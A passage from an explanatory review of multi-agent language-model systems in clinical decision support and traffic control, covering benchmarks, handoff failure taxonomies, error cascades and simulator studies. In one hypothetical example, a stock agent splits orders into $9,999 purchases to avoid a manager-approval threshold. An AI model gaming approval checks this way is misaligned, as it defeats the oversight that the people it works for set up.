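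*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), updated in 2026 with newer models, provides a more demanding test. The benchmark uses 100 written requests from doctors to specialists, plus 1,000 variants with changed details that should not affect the advice. Specialists and other doctors rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Following the advice as written could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the AI system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test.

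The team part of the study used three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A model could review its own answer, revise another model's answer, or merge several independent answers. Each agent received everything the earlier agents had received and written, so no information was lost. Even so, teams beat the best single model only when a strong model produced the final answer, and a poorly chosen order could make the advice worse.

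The final reviewer also scored 2.6 points higher when it reviewed another model's work than when it reviewed its own, on a scale that gives more weight to errors with worse consequences. The comparison kept the same final reviewer and the same number of agents, so it is some of the better evidence that different models catch errors that one model misses. The gain is modest, and the choice of final reviewer mattered more. Specialised clinical tools, which search medical references before they answer, had the lowest error rates among the individual systems, so better sources are another way to reduce harm.

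### Is it the team or the instructions?

Some teams differ from the single model in more than the number of agents. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that chooses between clot-dissolving drugs, surgical clot removal and standard treatment for stroke patients. One agent summarises the patient's records, a second reasons through four steps based on clinical guidelines, and a third must pick from a fixed list of options. The single models answered in free text without any of this help.

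On average across the models, the framework cut the share of cases with hallucinations (invented or unsupported content) from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with omissions from 38.5% to 24.5%. The accuracy of treatment choices also rose, for example from 68.5% to 83.0% with DeepSeek-R1. The records came from real patients at two hospitals, supplemented by published case reports.

The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the system to see what each contributed to the treatment choice:

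| Change | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add the four guideline steps | 6.3 points |
| Require a choice from a fixed list | 3.8 points |
| Add the summary agent | 0.6 points |

A designer could put the guideline steps and the list of options into a single model's prompt. The summary agent is the clearest case of one agent preparing work for another. It barely improved treatment choices, but it added 4.1 points when the models had to classify the cause of the stroke. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the summaries, so the weaker models also had help from a stronger one.

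Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects more cleanly in *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*. They compared how well one model and a team of seven specialist agents with an orchestrator detected seven warning signs that a headache has a dangerous cause, such as a stiff neck or a sudden, extremely severe onset. They tested each arrangement with plain questions and with detailed criteria from clinical guidelines. The 90 test cases came mostly from published case reports.

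The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of reported signs that are real with the share of real signs that the system finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Single, plain | Single, guidelines | Team, plain | Team, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-30b | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.568 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.603 |
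| Qwen-8b | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.519 |

With plain questions, the team did worse than the single model in four of the five rows. Adding the guidelines made each single model slightly worse and each team better. A likely explanation is that one small model applies seven sets of criteria poorly when given them all at once, while a specialist has to apply only one. This is the same benefit as in the workload study, on a smaller scale.

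The most dangerous error in this task is missing a warning sign, and the best team had no advantage in avoiding it. With Qwen-30b, the team found 79.6% of the signs, and the single model with plain questions found 80.6%. The team scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms.

### Google's personal health agent

Google's team of health agents consists of a data analyst, a medical expert and a coach, coordinated by an orchestrator. If a user asks why they have slept badly this week, the analyst examines the data from their watch, the medical expert interprets the findings, and the coach helps the user set a goal. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu et al., 2026), published in Nature, compared this team with a single agent and with the same three specialists working separately.

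After live conversations, 47% of the 45 users ranked the coordinated team first overall, 29% preferred the uncoordinated specialists and 24% the single agent. Three health experts who read the transcripts favored the coordinated team more strongly, ranking it first in 67% of conversations. The coordinated team needed fewer model calls than the uncoordinated specialists, so extra computing cannot explain its lead over them. It might explain the lead over the single agent, which averaged 3.0 calls and 36 seconds per response, compared with the team's 6.5 calls and 205 seconds.

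These ratings of conversations do not show whether anyone became healthier. The study's safety results are also narrower than its main comparison because they cover only one agent's summaries. Five clinicians reviewed health summaries that the medical expert agent had written for 30 people. They judged that 83% carried little or no potential for harm, 15% could cause mild harm and 2% could cause moderate to severe harm. These results do not show whether the full team would catch such errors or pass them on to the user.

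### Do both sides get the same computing?

Taken together, the clinical results suggest that splitting unrelated work helps a great deal and that a second model can catch some of the first one's errors. The main rival explanation is extra computing. A single model also improves if it may answer several times and take the most common answer. The clinical studies differ widely on this point:

| Study | Team | Single model |
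|---|---|---|
| Klang and colleagues, 80 tasks with GPT-4.1-mini | 60,000 tokens | 3.9 million tokens |
| Bedi and colleagues | Usually cheaper | Usually more expensive |
| Misaghi and colleagues | 9 calls per case | 1 call per case |
| Wu, Zhang and colleagues | Orchestrator and up to 7 specialists | 1 model |
| Heydari and colleagues | 6.5 calls per response | 3.0 calls per response |

Extra computing cannot explain the workload result, since the single agent used 65 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text) as the team and still did worse. It could explain part of the eye, headache and Google results, because none of those three studies let the single model answer several times and vote, or write several drafts and merge them.

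Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out what a fair opponent for a discussion would be. With $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, a discussion in which agents read one another's latest answers uses as many tokens as

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate answers from one model. Here $r$ is the length of an answer as a share of the prompt and answer together. If the two are equally long, five agents that talk for two rounds use as many tokens as 20 separate answers. Many studies compare such a team with just one.

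*PACE* also audits nine published studies of AI teams in general. Teams beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat one model sampled repeatedly. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single models that were sampled repeatedly or had a matched budget, and they were less accurate on average in each of the eight studies that included such comparisons. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that single agents matched or beat teams with the same reasoning budget on questions that require linking several facts.

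In results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi takes from Choi and colleagues (2025), five agents were more accurate when they voted than when they debated. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among the five agents 74.7% and a debate among the same five 71.5%. Debate was 4.5 points more accurate than a single answer, but the vote used the answers that the agents had written before the debate began, so debating made the team slower, more expensive and less accurate.

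### When discussion can help

Discussion changes answers in both directions. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer has a 20% chance of correcting it, and an agent with a right answer has a 10% chance of being talked out of it. A group that starts at 80% accuracy then drops to 76% after one round, because there are four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to fix. A group that starts at 50% rises to 55%. *PACE* shows that under these assumptions the break-even point is

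$$p^* = \frac{\tau_{\text{fix}}}{\tau_{\text{fix}} + \tau_{\text{lose}}}$$

where $\tau_{\text{fix}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lose}}$ are the two chances. In the example it is 67%. Real agents are probably more easily swayed when several others agree, which this simple version ignores.

The information each agent has also matters. If they all read the same patient file, discussion cannot add information about the patient, although it may help the models use the file better. A message can give the recipient new information if one agent has the scan and another has the pharmacy record, or if each controls a different intersection and sees a different queue.

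Giving agents different evidence does not guarantee success, however. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a test in which each agent held only part of the evidence needed to choose among four options. Agents that debated did better than a group that had a smaller budget and did not communicate. But they did worse than agents that received mismatched messages, and worse than random guessing. Agents can benefit from what the others know only if they disclose the relevant facts, pass them on accurately and interpret them correctly.

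## What goes wrong when agents pass work to one another?

When one agent hands work to another, its message may leave something out, use a word that the next agent interprets differently, or be out of date by the time it matters. Most measurements of these failures come from software, office and general-knowledge tasks. The hospital examples below are invented unless a named study tested them.

### How a message goes wrong

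Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious man, and the crew notes that he weighs "maybe 80 kg". An intake agent summarises this as "weight: 80 kg", which omits the number's provenance, or where it came from. A dosing agent that reads the summary cannot tell that the weight was estimated, so it treats the number as fact and calculates a dose to the nearest milligram. If the pharmacy and discharge agents copy the weight from the same summary, a reviewer who finds "80 kg" in three places may think that three sources confirm it.

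*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case in which the later agents in a forecasting pipeline committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

Ambiguous wording can do as much damage as a wrong number. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two agents handle a city's power outage. The agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is within safe limits but still too fragile for a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. Thousands of appliances come on at once, and the substation fails again. Similarly, in a hospital, an intensive care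 agent might call a patient on a ventilator "stable", and a bed-management agent might take that to mean the patient is ready to move.

An agent can leave out important context when it does not know what the next agent will need. An agent summarising a patient's notes for a heart specialist might omit a penicillin allergy because it is not relevant to the heart. If another agent later uses that summary to choose an antibiotic, it has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Even an agent that notices a gap may invent the missing detail instead of asking for it.

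A message can also become outdated before another agent reads it. For example, a patient's potassium may be normal at 8 am and low by noon because of a drug given in between. If the message doesn't include the time of the test, an agent that reads it at noon cannot detect that the result is out of date.

Finally, agents can get stuck. A dosing agent might wait for the pharmacy agent's approval while the pharmacy agent waits for a final dose to review. Neither has made a mistake, but the patient gets no drug. Agents can also repeat a failed request endlessly. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 failures in deployed agents, which includes runaway loops and unlimited retries.

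A loop shows up as a higher bill, but most of the other failures produce no error signal because the software has run exactly as designed. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that teams mostly fail through such silent errors of meaning.

### The arithmetic of a pipeline

If five agents each do their step correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

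$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

If each agent succeeds in 95% of cases and their errors are independent, a chain of five steps succeeds in about 77% of cases and a chain of ten in about 60%. Independence matters less here than it does for voting. All five steps could succeed in up to 95% of cases if every agent fails on the same difficult patients, and in 75% if no two agents fail on the same patient. The usual estimate of 77% is therefore close to the worst case.

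Checking each step can prevent most of these failures. If a check catches 80% of the errors at each step and the agent corrects them, each step fails 1% of the time and the whole pipeline succeeds in 95% of cases. But the checker has to look at something other than the message. If it reads only the summary, it cannot discover that the 80 kg was a guess. Checks also raise false alarms. If each of the five checks wrongly rejects 5% of good work, they will interrupt 23% of flawless cases at least once.

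Much the same is true of agents that work in parallel when the final answer depends on every part being right. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that $n$ unchecked workers can multiply a single agent's failure rate by at most $n$. An orchestrator that compares their outputs lowers this limit by an amount that depends on the share of errors it detects.

These calculations cover whether a case contains an error, but not how many decisions depend on that error. In another of Reid and colleagues' invented examples, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". One agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, another rearranges the factory's schedule, and a third books a fleet of trucks. Each agent responds sensibly to the information it received, but its action makes the mistake more expensive to undo.

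Some clinical evidence favours teams with a built-in check. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* (Gorenshtein, Shihada and colleagues, 2026) reviews a three-agent system that interprets electrical tests of nerves and muscles. One agent validates, one brings in medical knowledge and one writes the synthesis. Performance rose from 62.6% to 92.2%, but the review does not separate the validator's contribution from that of the added knowledge. Gorenshtein also led the study that produced this result, and the reviewers rated all 36 included studies as having a high risk of bias.

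### Two lists of failures

The best-known attempt to classify these problems is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built by reading execution traces, the full records of what agents wrote and did. It has 14 failure modes in three groups. The shares below come from an early version based on just over 200 traces from seven agent frameworks, as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* reports them:

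| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task's requirements, repeating a step, losing the conversation history | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input | 36.9% |
| Verification | Stopping too early, not checking the result, checking it wrongly | 21.3% |

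The collection has since grown to more than 1,600 traces, and *Maat* (2026), which designs checks for handoffs, notes that the percentages differ between versions. They still suggest that handoffs are a large part of the problem, but that a team can also fail because its designer gave it poor instructions or no proper check at the end.

Human annotators applied the categories consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Berkeley team built an LLM annotator to label traces in bulk. Its labels deserve more caution, because *MAESTRO* found that LLM judges can disagree about why the same output failed.

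A failure can be common without being important. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini-3-Flash, agents repeated steps in more than half of both successful and failed runs. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones. Part of that gap is expected almost by definition, because a team that submits a wrong answer has often just approved it. Even so, the result suggests that designers should put more effort into the final check than into preventing repeated steps.

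Reid and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute in Australia, took a different approach. Their six failure modes come from published research and reasoning about how organisations might use agents, so the list has no frequencies:

| Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | A usually competent agent makes an odd mistake and later agents build on it |
| Communication failure | Agents misread, lose or endlessly repeat messages |
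| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors until they agree on a wrong answer |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what the others know or will do |
| Mixed motives | Agents with separate goals work against each other |

The last of these can happen even when every agent is competent. In the report's example, one agent must keep a shop's shelves full and another must keep spending low. When the spending agent requires a manager's approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. A hospital could create the same conflict by telling one agent to admit patients quickly and another to keep beds free.

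### Do the lists fit hospitals and roads?

The mechanisms should carry over well, because any agents that exchange text can lose a source or misread a word. There is also some evidence that the MAST labels work beyond the tasks they came from. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), together with IBM Research, used them to sort the failures of agents that investigate faults in computer systems, although that is still a software task.

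The percentages are unlikely to carry over to healthcare and transport. A coding agent can run a test and learn within seconds that its program is broken, but a diagnostic agent may have to wait days for a biopsy to show that it was wrong. Verification failures could therefore be both more common in medicine and harder to count. They can also differ in severity, since repeating a step in a coding task wastes a little money, but repeating a drug order could give a patient a double dose. Neither list ranks failures by the harm they cause, and Reid and colleagues deliberately leave this out because it depends on the setting. Traffic also keeps moving while agents exchange messages, so every report is slightly out of date when it arrives.

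Both lists mainly describe teams under one organisation's control. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their own private records, as a hospital's agent and an outside imaging company's agent would. Some MAST failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, cannot occur there because the agents share no history. But new failures can occur. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent has the capability it needs, or may choose a partner because of how that partner's description is worded. A hospital that uses MAST as a checklist for such a network would miss these new failures.

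### How far errors spread in experiments

Errors do not always grow as they pass along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models write on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model received the original prompt and any earlier answers, then wrote a new version. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored how poorly each claim was supported, from 0 (fully supported) to 1.

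In the three-model chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, while factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. Following individual claims from one model to the next helps to explain both changes:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Made less wrong | 19.4% |
| Error kept | 21.3% |
| Error made worse | 7.3% |
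| Deleted | 11.4% |
| "Overcorrected", so that a true claim was lost or distorted | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

So the answers improved partly because they contained less. Deleting text from a discharge letter might remove the instruction telling the patient when to come back.

The design also makes the improvement look larger than it probably was. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer in the main test, DeepSeek-V3 the second and LLaMA-3-70B the third. LLaMA's overall score is identical to the score for third place, so some of the fall may reflect LLaMA doing better on this measure. In a separate comparison that varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it wrote last and 0.418 when it wrote first, which suggests that seeing earlier answers does help.

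This result may not extend to facts about a particular patient. A model can use what it learned in training to correct another model's mistake about photosynthesis, but it can't correct a mistake about the weight of the man in the ambulance this way, because no model's training data includes his weight.

Kim and colleagues, in their Google and MIT study of how agent systems scale, compared team designs across 260 combinations of model, design and task. The tasks included web research, financial analysis and coding, with computing budgets matched between teams and single agents. The study is often cited for its "error amplification" figures, which set a single agent at 1:

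| Team design | Error amplification |
|---|---|
| Separate agents whose outputs are simply joined together | 17.2 |
| Discussion | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator, with some messages between workers | 5.1 |
| Orchestrator only | 4.4 |

The 17-fold figure in the top row is an estimate, based on the execution traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not a ratio of failure rates. The separate agents failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as the single agents, which failed on 53%. Once the researchers took other features of the teams into account, error amplification no longer significantly predicted success.

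Whether the task could be divided mattered much more. In financial analysis, agents could study regulation, company filings and operations at the same time, and an orchestrated team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In a planning task based on Minecraft, each step depended on the one before, as it does in diagnosis. Every team design did worse than the single agent, and the orchestrated team's success rate fell from 57% to 28%. To craft one item, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished. The team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed doing separately.

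Other work complicates the case for orchestrators. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error as an infection that passes between agents. It spreads in the early stages if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $\beta$ is the strength with which an agent picks up an error from another, $\delta$ is the rate at which agents recover, and $\rho(A)$ is a number that rises with how densely the agents are connected. For four agents that all read one another it is 3, and for an orchestrator with three workers it is about 1.7. On connections alone, then, the orchestrated team should be safer.

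The experiments found the reverse, with errors spreading quickly through teams with a central hub and more slowly through decentralised ones. In one version of the fitted model, $\beta$ was 0.67 for the hub teams and 0.37 for the decentralised teams, which would outweigh the difference in connections. The two studies are compatible if a hub's effect depends on what the orchestrator does with a message. An orchestrator that compares its workers' outputs can stop a mistake, while one that accepts the mistake will send it to every worker at once.

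### Old test results on a surgical ward

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, put several of these failures together in a case about care after an operation. They constructed it to argue for testing whole sequences of actions, and it did not happen to a real patient:

1. A patient reports a new symptom.
2. An agent retrieves kidney test results that are 105 minutes old, although the limit for decisions about medicines is 60 minutes.
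3. The agent classes the symptom as routine discomfort. In a repeat run with the same complaint in different words, it gives a different answer.
4. It drafts advice to adjust a medicine and does not alert the clinical staff.
5. It logs the episode as resolved, without recording which results it relied on.
6. A follow-up task enters the nurses' queue at low priority and misses the shift handover.

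Every part could pass its own test, because the retrieval tool returns a well-formed record, the classifier meets its accuracy target and the advice is fluent. Only someone who looks at the whole sequence can see that a patient with a possible complication has received advice based on old results without any nurse or doctor knowing.

The 60-minute limit is an arbitrary example, and many wards would count a kidney test from less than two hours ago as recent. Age is also a crude guide to whether a fact is still true, as Mirto and colleagues acknowledge. An old result may still hold, while one from ten minutes ago is already out of date if the patient has started bleeding since. The failure to alert anyone is therefore more serious than the old results, because a nurse at the bedside might have noticed the problem whatever the computer showed.

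The evidence supports only part of this case. Earlier research found that LLMs sometimes give unsafe answers to patients' medical questions, but it tested only single answers. Mirto and colleagues added the old results and the missed handover.

### The wrong patient's record

An agent can also pass on an accurate result that belongs to another patient. Agents can request records through FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) warns that a misattributed laboratory value could mislead later decisions.

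Suppose a ward has two patients called Maria Lopez, and an agent that searches by name retrieves a dangerously high potassium result for the wrong one. It tells the treatment agent, "Maria Lopez, potassium 6.8, urgent." The message is complete and recent, so checks for missing or stale information would not stop it. The treatment agent may then recommend a potassium-lowering drug for a woman who does not need it, while the other Maria Lopez goes untreated.

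Ordinary software can catch some of these errors. *Maat* includes a rule that checks whether successive messages refer to the same person or thing. The rule would catch a patient number that changed between messages. If the first agent had attached the right patient's number to another patient's result, though, the rule would miss the error, because the number would match at every later handoff. To catch that error, the software would have to check the result against the laboratory record.

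Mistakes may also begin before agents exchange any messages, when a model reads a table of records. For *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026) gave nine models tables of 5 to 25 rows and columns, drawn from 50,000 emergency department visits, and asked for numerical answers. They tested each model alone, so the study does not measure how far an error would spread through a team.

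## How do agent teams fail when they manage traffic?

Agents at neighbouring intersections can lose or misread information just as hospital agents can. Traffic adds two hazards. Cars keep moving while a model computes its answer, and every green light changes the traffic reaching the next intersection. Researchers have studied these hazards almost entirely in simulators and simple games. In those settings, LLM agents often match or beat conventional controllers on average travel time, but an agent with a good average can still make dangerous decisions.

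### Turning traffic into text

*LLMLight* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents an early design in which a model, like the intersection agents described earlier, reads vehicle counts as text and picks a phase from a list. The prompt advises the model to put long queues first and give less weight to distant cars, and the chosen phase stays green for 30 seconds. In one example, seven cars were waiting to turn left from the north and south and five to go straight from the east and west, so the model gave the green to the left turns.

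Lai and colleagues tested this in CityFlow, an open-source traffic simulator, and the results depended heavily on the model. On a network of 12 intersections in Jinan, China, the average trip took 275 seconds with GPT-4 and 537 seconds with ChatGPT-3.5, compared with 482 seconds with fixed timing. In Hangzhou, the average trip took 1,136 seconds with a small Llama 3 model, nearly twice as long as with signal phases chosen at random. After the model was trained further, starting by copying GPT-4's decisions, the average fell to 312 seconds.

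The best conventional method was MaxPressure, which uses no language model. It compares the queue on each approach to a junction with the queue on the road that approach leads into, and gives the green light to the phase with the largest difference. Trips in Jinan took 282 seconds with MaxPressure and 274 with the best version of LLMLight.

The team also announced a partnership to deploy LLMLight on real roads. Fifteen people, including traffic police and experienced drivers, approved of its reasoning in five scenarios, but they judged its written explanations without watching it control traffic.

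### Watching the neighbours

An LLMLight agent sees only the traffic at its own intersection. *CoLLMLight* (Yuan, Lai and Liu, 2025) also shows each agent the nearby lanes upstream and downstream. The agents do not negotiate. Each one reads its neighbours' recent traffic and signals, forecasts how each signal phase would affect traffic, and then chooses a phase. To save time, it skips the forecast when few nearby lanes are congested.

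The table shows average travel times in CityFlow, in seconds:

| Controller | Jinan, 12 intersections | New York, 196 intersections |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 482 | 1,536 |
| MaxPressure | 283 | 1,223 |
| Advanced-CoLight (reinforcement learning) | 414 | 1,038 |
| LLMLight | 275 | 1,187 |
| CoLLMLight | 276 | 921 |

Monitoring neighbouring intersections reduced travel time by 22% in New York but made no difference in Jinan. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to New York's busiest intersections, which send far more traffic to one another than Jinan's do.

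The comparison puts reinforcement learning at a disadvantage, because all the trained controllers learned on one artificial network and were then tested in cities outside their training. Trips in Jinan took 414 seconds with Advanced-CoLight in this test, but 275 seconds in the LLMLight study, where it had trained on local traffic. The LLM's advantage over Advanced-CoLight in Jinan is therefore that the LLM adapts to a new city without retraining. A city that can train a controller on its own streets may gain little from an LLM.

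Agents took longer and made more mistakes when they received data on every nearby lane instead of only those more than half full. They also performed worse when the prompt included too much history.

### Sending cars onto a full road

Yuan and colleagues publish one CoLLMLight decision in full, which illustrates how easily spillback can start. Each lane holds about 33 cars, and one lane at a neighbouring intersection already held 30. If a green light sent ten more cars into that lane before any left, about seven would not fit and could block the intersection behind them.

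The prompt therefore tells the agent never to let a downstream lane fill up, and to estimate how many cars each choice would add. In the published example, the model failed to do this. Its forecasts for all four phases put the road downstream at 51.52% full, but one included eight cars turning left onto that road, which would fill another 24% of it unless other cars left. The model appears to have copied the latest observed figures instead of calculating new ones.

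It then chose the east–west phase to relieve the crowded lane upstream, although it had forecast that the lane would stay at 91% whichever phase it picked. This released two cars while six waited to turn left. Another car had already waited 4.8 minutes, despite an instruction not to keep any lane waiting too long. By comparison, the actuated signal in the earlier side-street example never keeps a driver waiting more than 50 seconds.

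The example is meant to illustrate how the agent works, and a single case can't establish an error rate. But the explanation is fluent, and an operator would have to check it against the tables to notice the contradiction.

Better forecasts would not remove the problem entirely, because neighbouring agents choose at the same time. One may send ten cars towards an intersection just as the agent there decides to hold that road at red. The agents could agree on a plan first, but each round of negotiation needs more model calls. Yuan and colleagues avoid negotiation because it would make the signals respond too slowly.

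### Making way for an ambulance

*Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system, REG-TSC, which handles emergency vehicles as well as ordinary traffic. An LLM first condenses records of past emergencies into short pieces of advice. When an ambulance is at an intersection or due to pass through it, the agent there looks up the most relevant advice and reasons at length about when the ambulance will arrive. Otherwise it answers more quickly.

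The tests used SUMO, another traffic simulator, with networks of 17 to 177 intersections and usually six emergency vehicles. In the lighter of two Jinan tests, emergency vehicles waited 12 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds when the researchers removed the emergency reasoning. But in the heavier Hangzhou test, they waited longer with REG-TSC (130 seconds) than with GPT-4o Mini (111 seconds). Each average covers only six vehicles, so one badly delayed ambulance could account for that gap, and chance could equally have exaggerated the better results.

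The main comparison leaves out fixed timing, MaxPressure, and the most obvious alternative, a simple rule that turns the light green when an ambulance approaches. The simulated ambulances have to queue behind other cars, whereas real drivers often pull aside.

None of these three signal studies measures crashes or how long pedestrians wait. The agents also receive vehicle counts straight from the simulator, while a real detector can miss cars or break.

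### Losing track of front and rear

Driving leaves less room for error than choosing a signal phase. In *MACRO-LLM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents drive eight simulated cars in a line. The cars had to keep 20 metres apart at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Each agent saw only its own car and its immediate neighbours. The agents proposed accelerations to one another, negotiated for up to three rounds and acted every half second.

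Agents sometimes confused the car in front with the car behind. Speeding up a little makes sense if the car behind is only 5 metres away, but an agent that confuses the two would speed up towards a car 5 metres ahead.

The agents also made poor numerical estimates when they predicted several steps ahead. They lost track of which vehicle was which when a prompt contained many similar names, for example when Vehicle 2 proposed one action to Vehicle 1 and another to Vehicle 3. Some agents then attributed an action to the wrong car or forgot which car they were controlling.

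Chen and colleagues say these errors happened "occasionally" but give no rates. Even a low rate would matter. Eight cars that each act every half second make 960 decisions a minute, so one error per thousand decisions would mean about one error a minute.

The negotiating team nevertheless drove well on average. When the cars had to catch up with a faster vehicle ahead, their typical error in the gap was 1.2 metres. Without summaries of the traffic beyond their immediate neighbours, the error rose to 3.9 metres. Giving every agent the complete raw data instead of a summary reduced it only to 3.1 metres. As with the signals, a short, relevant summary helped more than the complete data.

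### The cars do not wait for the model

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres during a two-second model call. If the car was 25 metres from the stop line when the agent received the data, it may be in the intersection by the time the answer arrives.

Signal agents can tolerate some delay. REG-TSC takes 4.07 seconds per decision on average. If a queue moves off at one car every two seconds, the agent's count will be wrong by about two cars per lane, which rarely matters for a 30-second green. But four seconds is too long for an actuated signal that ends its green when a gap opens in the traffic.

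Emergencies leave less time for delay. In REG-TSC's published example, an ambulance is 277 metres from the stop line and moving at 17.4 metres per second, so it will reach the line in 15.9 seconds. Five cars are queuing in its lane. If the lights take 5 seconds to change and each car takes 2 seconds to clear, an immediate decision empties the lane in 15 seconds, about a second before the ambulance arrives. With a four-second delay, the lane takes 19 seconds to empty, so the ambulance has to brake. The real delay might be longer, because the 4.07-second average also covers the quicker decisions that agents make when no ambulance is near.

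Most tests would miss the effect of slow decisions on traffic. Simulators such as CityFlow and SUMO move the traffic forward only when the test program triggers the next step, so the cars can stand still while the model works. Yuan and colleagues report how long their model takes separately from travel time. Unless the test program adds the delay to the simulation, a model that needs a minute for each decision gets the same travel-time score as one that makes the same decisions in a second.

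In the extreme case of the line of eight cars, each agent made about 837 model calls during a 60-second drive, and each call to GPT-4o took 5.99 seconds. An agent's calls would take about 84 minutes if it made them one after another.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system is too slow for direct control, and intend it to give occasional instructions to a faster controller. Consulting the agents every 5 seconds instead of every half second would cut the 84 minutes to about 8. They estimate that running a smaller model locally would make each call about ten times faster. With both changes, the system would run in roughly real time, but the smaller models drove worse. One of them, Qwen3-flash, had a typical gap error of 3.5 metres.

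### Sending everyone down the same road

Navigation agents can cause a jam even when each gives sensible advice and every message is honest. Suppose a crash closes a main road and 1,000 drivers ask their agents for another route. The northern road takes 10 minutes when empty and the southern road takes 15, and each takes a minute longer for every 50 cars on it. The agents all see empty roads and choose the northern one, which then takes 30 minutes. The next 1,000 drivers' agents see 30 minutes to the north and 15 to the south, so they all choose the southern road, which then takes 35. If the agents had sent 625 cars from each group north and 375 south, every driver would have arrived in 22.5 minutes.

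In a shared-cause failure, agents fail together because they use the same model or data. This problem is older than LLMs. *Improving Urban Mobility* (2022) describes how vehicles that all avoid one route can congest the alternative, so that traffic swings back and forth between them.

*LLM-ABM for Transportation* (Liu, Yang and Yin, 2025) reports the same thing with 40 LLM agents that stood in for commuters. On the first day, all 40 chose the same road and the trip took 140 minutes. After six days of learning from experience, they had split into groups of 15 and 25, and each trip took 65 minutes. LLM agents can therefore learn to spread out, but learning over several days is too slow to help drivers who need a way round a crash.

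In a second experiment, the agents chose when to leave for work. Their only road had a bottleneck that let one car through per minute. The agents tended to leave earlier, meet congestion and then leave earlier still, unless the prompt reminded them that other drivers were adjusting too. With the reminder, the share of agents who arrived late fell from over 40% to 16% during the 40-day test.

The agents were still crowding together in the last ten days, when 97% of departures fell within the same 15 minutes. The textbook solution spreads departures over 40 minutes. Liu and colleagues also found that arrivals were spread over about 40 minutes, close to the textbook solution, but the bottleneck would space out arrivals whatever the agents did.

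Telling agents what the others are doing may not help. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 copies of a model choose repeatedly between two equally good routes, where the stable outcome is nine on each. In a sample log, 13 agents took the same route in the first round and 17 did in another. The agents' choices were more stable when they received less information about what the others chose. Giving them a short summary of past rounds and telling them how much better they could have done also helped.

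The same study includes Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's trip longer because each driver has a reason to use it. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) cites observations of the paradox in real traffic in New York, Boston and Seoul. Navigation agents that all recommend a newly opened shortcut could have the same effect.

### What conventional controllers do better, and where language helps

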